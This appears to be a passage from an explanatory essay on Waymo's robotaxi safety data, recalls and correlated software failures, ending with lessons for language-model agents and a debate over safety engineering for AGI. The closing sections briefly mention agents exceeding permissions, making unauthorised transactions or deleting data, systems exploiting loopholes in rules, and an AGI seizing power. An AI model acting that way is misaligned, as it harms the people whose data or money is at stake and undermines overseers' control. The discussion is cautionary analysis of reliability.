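San Francisco had the largest reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's analysis, but a much smaller reduction in overall crashes in the IIHS study. The difference may arise partly because the studies cover different kinds of crash and different periods, but Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable may also contribute. If people in a city seldom report minor collisions, the human crash rate there will look low, while the IIHS method will still count a Waymo collision that should have been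 reported.

The study's methods were independent, but its mileage data and crash reports came from the companies. Its main contribution is that outside researchers, using a different definition of a crash, also found a large reduction.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of the cars' injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for people. Crashes at junctions fell by 96%. Many of the remaining crashes are therefore other people's mistakes, which a better driving network can only partly prevent. Some may still be the car's fault, for instance if it brakes when nobody behind expects it to.

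### What critics object to

Infobae reports that, according to critics, comparing driverless cars with human-driven ones mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because the driverless cars are new and full of sensors, while the average human-driven car is old and some drivers are distracted. But Waymo cites evidence that automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, so braking alone would prevent roughly one crash in eight. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

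The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and this objection is harder to answer. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It can't make the same comparison with real crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The published crash rates therefore don't show whether Waymo is safer than a careful driver.

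Waymo's cars often travel empty, which probably lowers the injury count a little because there are fewer people inside to injure. But the injury figures also include people outside the car. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and airbag crashes fell by just as much as injury crashes.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that pooled figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports. Pooling also combines every version of the software. Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes to analyse. That is true, but it also means the total is weak evidence about the version now on the road. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week and has a serious-injury crash about once every five months. If a new release doubled that rate, the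 company could replace the software several times before there were enough crashes to detect the problem.

Raw crash counts can also make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are. Waymo reported 797 crashes between March and September 2026, according to Infobae, but federal rules count very minor contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians and cyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because there were more cars, while the crash rate per mile has been falling.

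### What the mileage shows about deaths

At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, even driving that far without a death would not be quite enough to show that the cars are no worse than people, which Kalra and Paddock said would take 275 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it includes them in the serious-injury category.

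Infobae describes the one death that Waymo reported between March and September 2026. A human driver in Dallas hit a pedestrian, who was thrown to the ground and then struck a Waymo car. Counting every crash regardless of fault is reasonable when there are hundreds of crashes, but when only three deaths are expected, one case like this could change the death rate by a third. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark, since it includes deaths on freeways and country roads.

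Better evidence may come sooner than the RAND figures suggest. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 11 billion miles was for cars only 20% safer than human drivers. If Waymo's cars really cause 80% fewer deaths, they would have an 87% chance of passing a test of whether they are safer than the national average, one that covers about 570 million miles and allows at most two deaths. At its present pace, the fleet would drive that far in about a year and a half.

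Until then, the best evidence comes from reconstructions. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent most of the deaths people now cause. But reconstructions can't reveal new kinds of serious accident that only a machine would cause. For example, a Cruise car tried to pull over while a pedestrian was underneath it, though she survived.

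### Tesla's missing denominator

Nobody outside Tesla can make a similar comparison for its robotaxis. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't check Tesla's claim that its technology is safer than human drivers. Its early robotaxi rides also had an employee on board, so anyone judging the system would have to count those miles separately from unsupervised ones. Tesla's much longer record with driver assistance doesn't show how safe its cars are without a driver, because a person was there to correct their mistakes.

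The Los Angeles Times also reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin. One day is too little time to estimate its failure rate.

Tesla could provide some evidence of safety over a fairly modest distance. In the part of Austin where Waymo operates, the benchmark for human drivers is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. If Tesla's cars drove about 920,000 driverless miles on similar streets without an injury crash, that would show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than people. Showing that they match Waymo's rate in the same city would take about 5.8 million such miles.

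### Stopped school buses

Most of Waymo's best-known recent failures caused no collision, so they hardly appear in the crash figures. One involved school buses, which American drivers must stop for when the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. It began with a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles.

These two aims first conflicted when Waymo released new software in August 2025 that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. A car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations between September and November. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and announced a recall in December that covered all 3,067 affected cars. In a recall like this, the company replaces the software remotely.

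In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of Waymo's fix because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo installed it. The company says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin that January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, which reversed the car's correct decision, and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus, so judging driverless cars fairly would require knowing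 how often human drivers pass stopped school buses.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars with the same flaw.

Waymo responded the same day by shrinking the operating domain, changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, while engineers worked on a permanent fix. But CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were still entering flooded streets.

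### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

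Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company changed the software to address both, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and added more remote assistance. It recalled 3,871 cars and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

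According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the failure recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped using freeways elsewhere too.

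Eight days later the company filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix when it announced the recall. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signal before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already updated the software for that problem.

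### The power cut

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests for help at dark traffic lights than its remote assistants could handle. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. Waymo suspended the service and later said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark junctions. Only another large power cut would fully test that change.

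Stopping is usually the safe choice for a single car, but dozens of cars stopping in the same district can block a fire engine. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this danger, because the car would wait a few seconds, receive an answer and drive on.

### One flaw in every car

In the school-bus, flood and construction recalls, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected cars had the defect. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, the others probably will too. Human drivers also misread cones, but they seldom do so for the same reason at the same time. The cars' errors are correlated, like those of several copies of a language model that all give the same wrong answer.

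An average crash rate can hide this risk. The fleet usually takes about four months to have 45 injury crashes. If an unusual event such as an ice storm exposed a flaw that made 1% of the fleet crash, there would be 45 crashes in one day. Even if this happened only once in ten years, the emergency services would have to deal with all 45 crashes at once.

A correction to shared software also reaches every car. Waymo installed its school-bus fix throughout the fleet in 12 days, and no authority could retrain every human driver in Austin that quickly. But the first fixes for school buses and construction zones did not end either problem, and an incomplete fix leaves every car with the flaw.

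More training on images might not have prevented all of these failures. The car in the flood had detected the water, and the cars at the school buses had already begun to stop, but in both cases the software then took the wrong action. Waymo's quickest remedy was often to change where the cars could go rather than how they drove. Its crash figures therefore measure the whole service, including its maps, weather rules and remote staff, and not how the driving network would perform without them.

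Sometimes it isn't clear whether the software failed. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car was going about 17 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone, according to Head Topics. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time. A person who knows that children run out from between parked cars may slow down long before seeing a child.

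### What carries over to language models and agents

Waymo's record shows that a system built around neural networks can reach almost eight nines per mile for serious-injury crashes and do better than people at a difficult task. This is good evidence that learned systems are not inherently too erratic for dangerous work. But several features of driving made this reliability possible, and the work of general-purpose agents often lacks them.

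A driverless car operates in a limited domain and can do little besides steer, accelerate, brake and signal. A separate program can check whether its planned path runs into something. When roads flooded, Waymo could remove the risky ones from its map within a day. A coding agent with access to a command line can do almost anything a computer can, and no map shows which commands are dangerous in a particular company's systems. Developers can create something like an operating domain by limiting the agent's permissions, as a restricted token would have done for PocketOS, but tighter limits also reduce the range of tasks the agent can do.

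A driverless car can also usually stop. Stopping is sometimes even safer for a language-model agent, because a half-written letter can wait indefinitely, while a stopped car can block the street. However, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave both the old and new copies unusable. The agent also has to recognise the danger before it acts.

Harm on the road is fairly easy to measure because police record crashes, airbag deployment is easy to verify, and every car has an odometer. Even so, IIHS researchers had to discard hundreds of duplicate reports, and the institute's president, David Harkey, said the data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Language-model agents have no standard unit of exposure comparable to a mile. They also lack a human benchmark, since nobody records how often per thousand tasks human administrators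 make errors such as deleting the wrong database.

Most importantly, each failure on the road does limited harm. Waymo discovered the school-bus flaw from its own monitoring and could work on it before any car had hit a child. An agent that books travel or answers letters can improve in the same way, but learning from failures doesn't work when nobody can undo the failure, such as when an agent helps somebody release a dangerous virus.

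Language models pose the same danger of shared flaws as driverless cars, but on a larger scale. Thousands of companies may run agents on the same model. If an update to a popular cloud service made that model misread a warning, agents could delete data at many of these companies on the same afternoon. People may also search for such flaws, and an attack that works on one copy of the model will often work on the others.

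The bus failure also resembles some of the failures of agents. Waymo's cars had two sensible aims, to stay stopped for school buses and not to obstruct them, and a change elsewhere in the software altered which one took priority. OpenAI similarly found it hard to balance GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence in finishing tasks against staying within its permissions. Testing each aim separately would miss such conflicts, so developers need to test situations in which the aims conflict and repeat those tests after every update.

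### The dispute over safety engineering

Some people at AI companies think developers should borrow much more from established safety engineering. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that adopting the best practices of other engineering fields would be enough to make AI safe. He said that people worried about human extinction had rejected these practices wholesale, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" such a clever group had ever made. A year later he proposed writing hundreds of pages that specify how a system should behave in each application and how much error is tolerable.

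Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence, which here includes a system that could found and run a company by itself). Byrnes used to be a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. The package worked even though they could not test it there first.

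According to Byrnes, such engineers know exactly what a device must do and the conditions it will operate in. They have a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts. They take detailed measurements during tests and compare them with the model's predictions, because a mismatch can reveal something they overlooked even when the device passes.

Byrnes argues that nobody could write the required specification for an AGI. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, no document could have told him how to run a cloud-computing business, because the modern form of that business did not exist. An AGI doing similar work would be valuable because it could handle tasks that nobody had described. Byrnes still thinks the engineers' methods are the minimum for getting something right the first time in new conditions, and that an AGI with a chance to seize power would be such a case.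 He concludes that AI companies are nowhere near ready to build one.

One answer to Byrnes is that developers need only specify what a system must not do. Byrnes replies that a clever system will find loopholes in a list of prohibitions if it follows only their wording. He adds that if it reliably follows their spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. This goes too far for present systems, because detail can help a model that is neither looking for loopholes nor able to guess exactly what its user wants. In OpenAI's test, a written policy on when to ask for confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions about fivefold. One commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that much of the safety work on current chatbots consists of writing an ever longer specification.

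Another commenter recommends Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent and work back to the conditions that make them possible. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, they would design the system to keep the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Engineers can set such restrictions without a complete description of good behaviour. Waymo's flood restrictions are one example, and a rule that no agent may hold a token that can delete both a database and its backups would be another.

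A third commenter suggests seeking very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single answer from a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes accepts that language models may become this reliable in familiar conditions, but compares such a model to a car that works perfectly on a warm, dry indoor track and may still fail immediately in cold rain. He thinks only a deep understanding of the system could justify confidence about conditions that nobody can test.

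Others in the discussion hope to combine many AI systems so that the well-behaved ones catch those that misbehave, as engineers build dependable networks from unreliable computers. This works only if the systems fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. An engineer who had worked on large cloud systems adds that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each improvement takes far more effort than the last, partly because the system has to stay simple and change slowly. AI companies currently do the opposite, replacing their models every few months with more complicated ones.

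People disagree most strongly about whether gradual progress removes the need for such understanding. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers might find and repair its faults while they are still minor. Byrnes compares this to testing whether a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere by starting with a small one and increasing the yield. The small tests are safe, but they don't make the large one safe.

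Waymo's record gives some support to each side. Its cars moved from quiet suburbs to dense cities over several years, and they still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Safety engineering therefore works for a learned system even without a complete specification or a full understanding of the network. But when Waymo expanded further, to freeways, its cars drove into construction zones in April, in May and, after a recall and a fix, again in November. The company could tolerate these three failures because none of them injured anyone.
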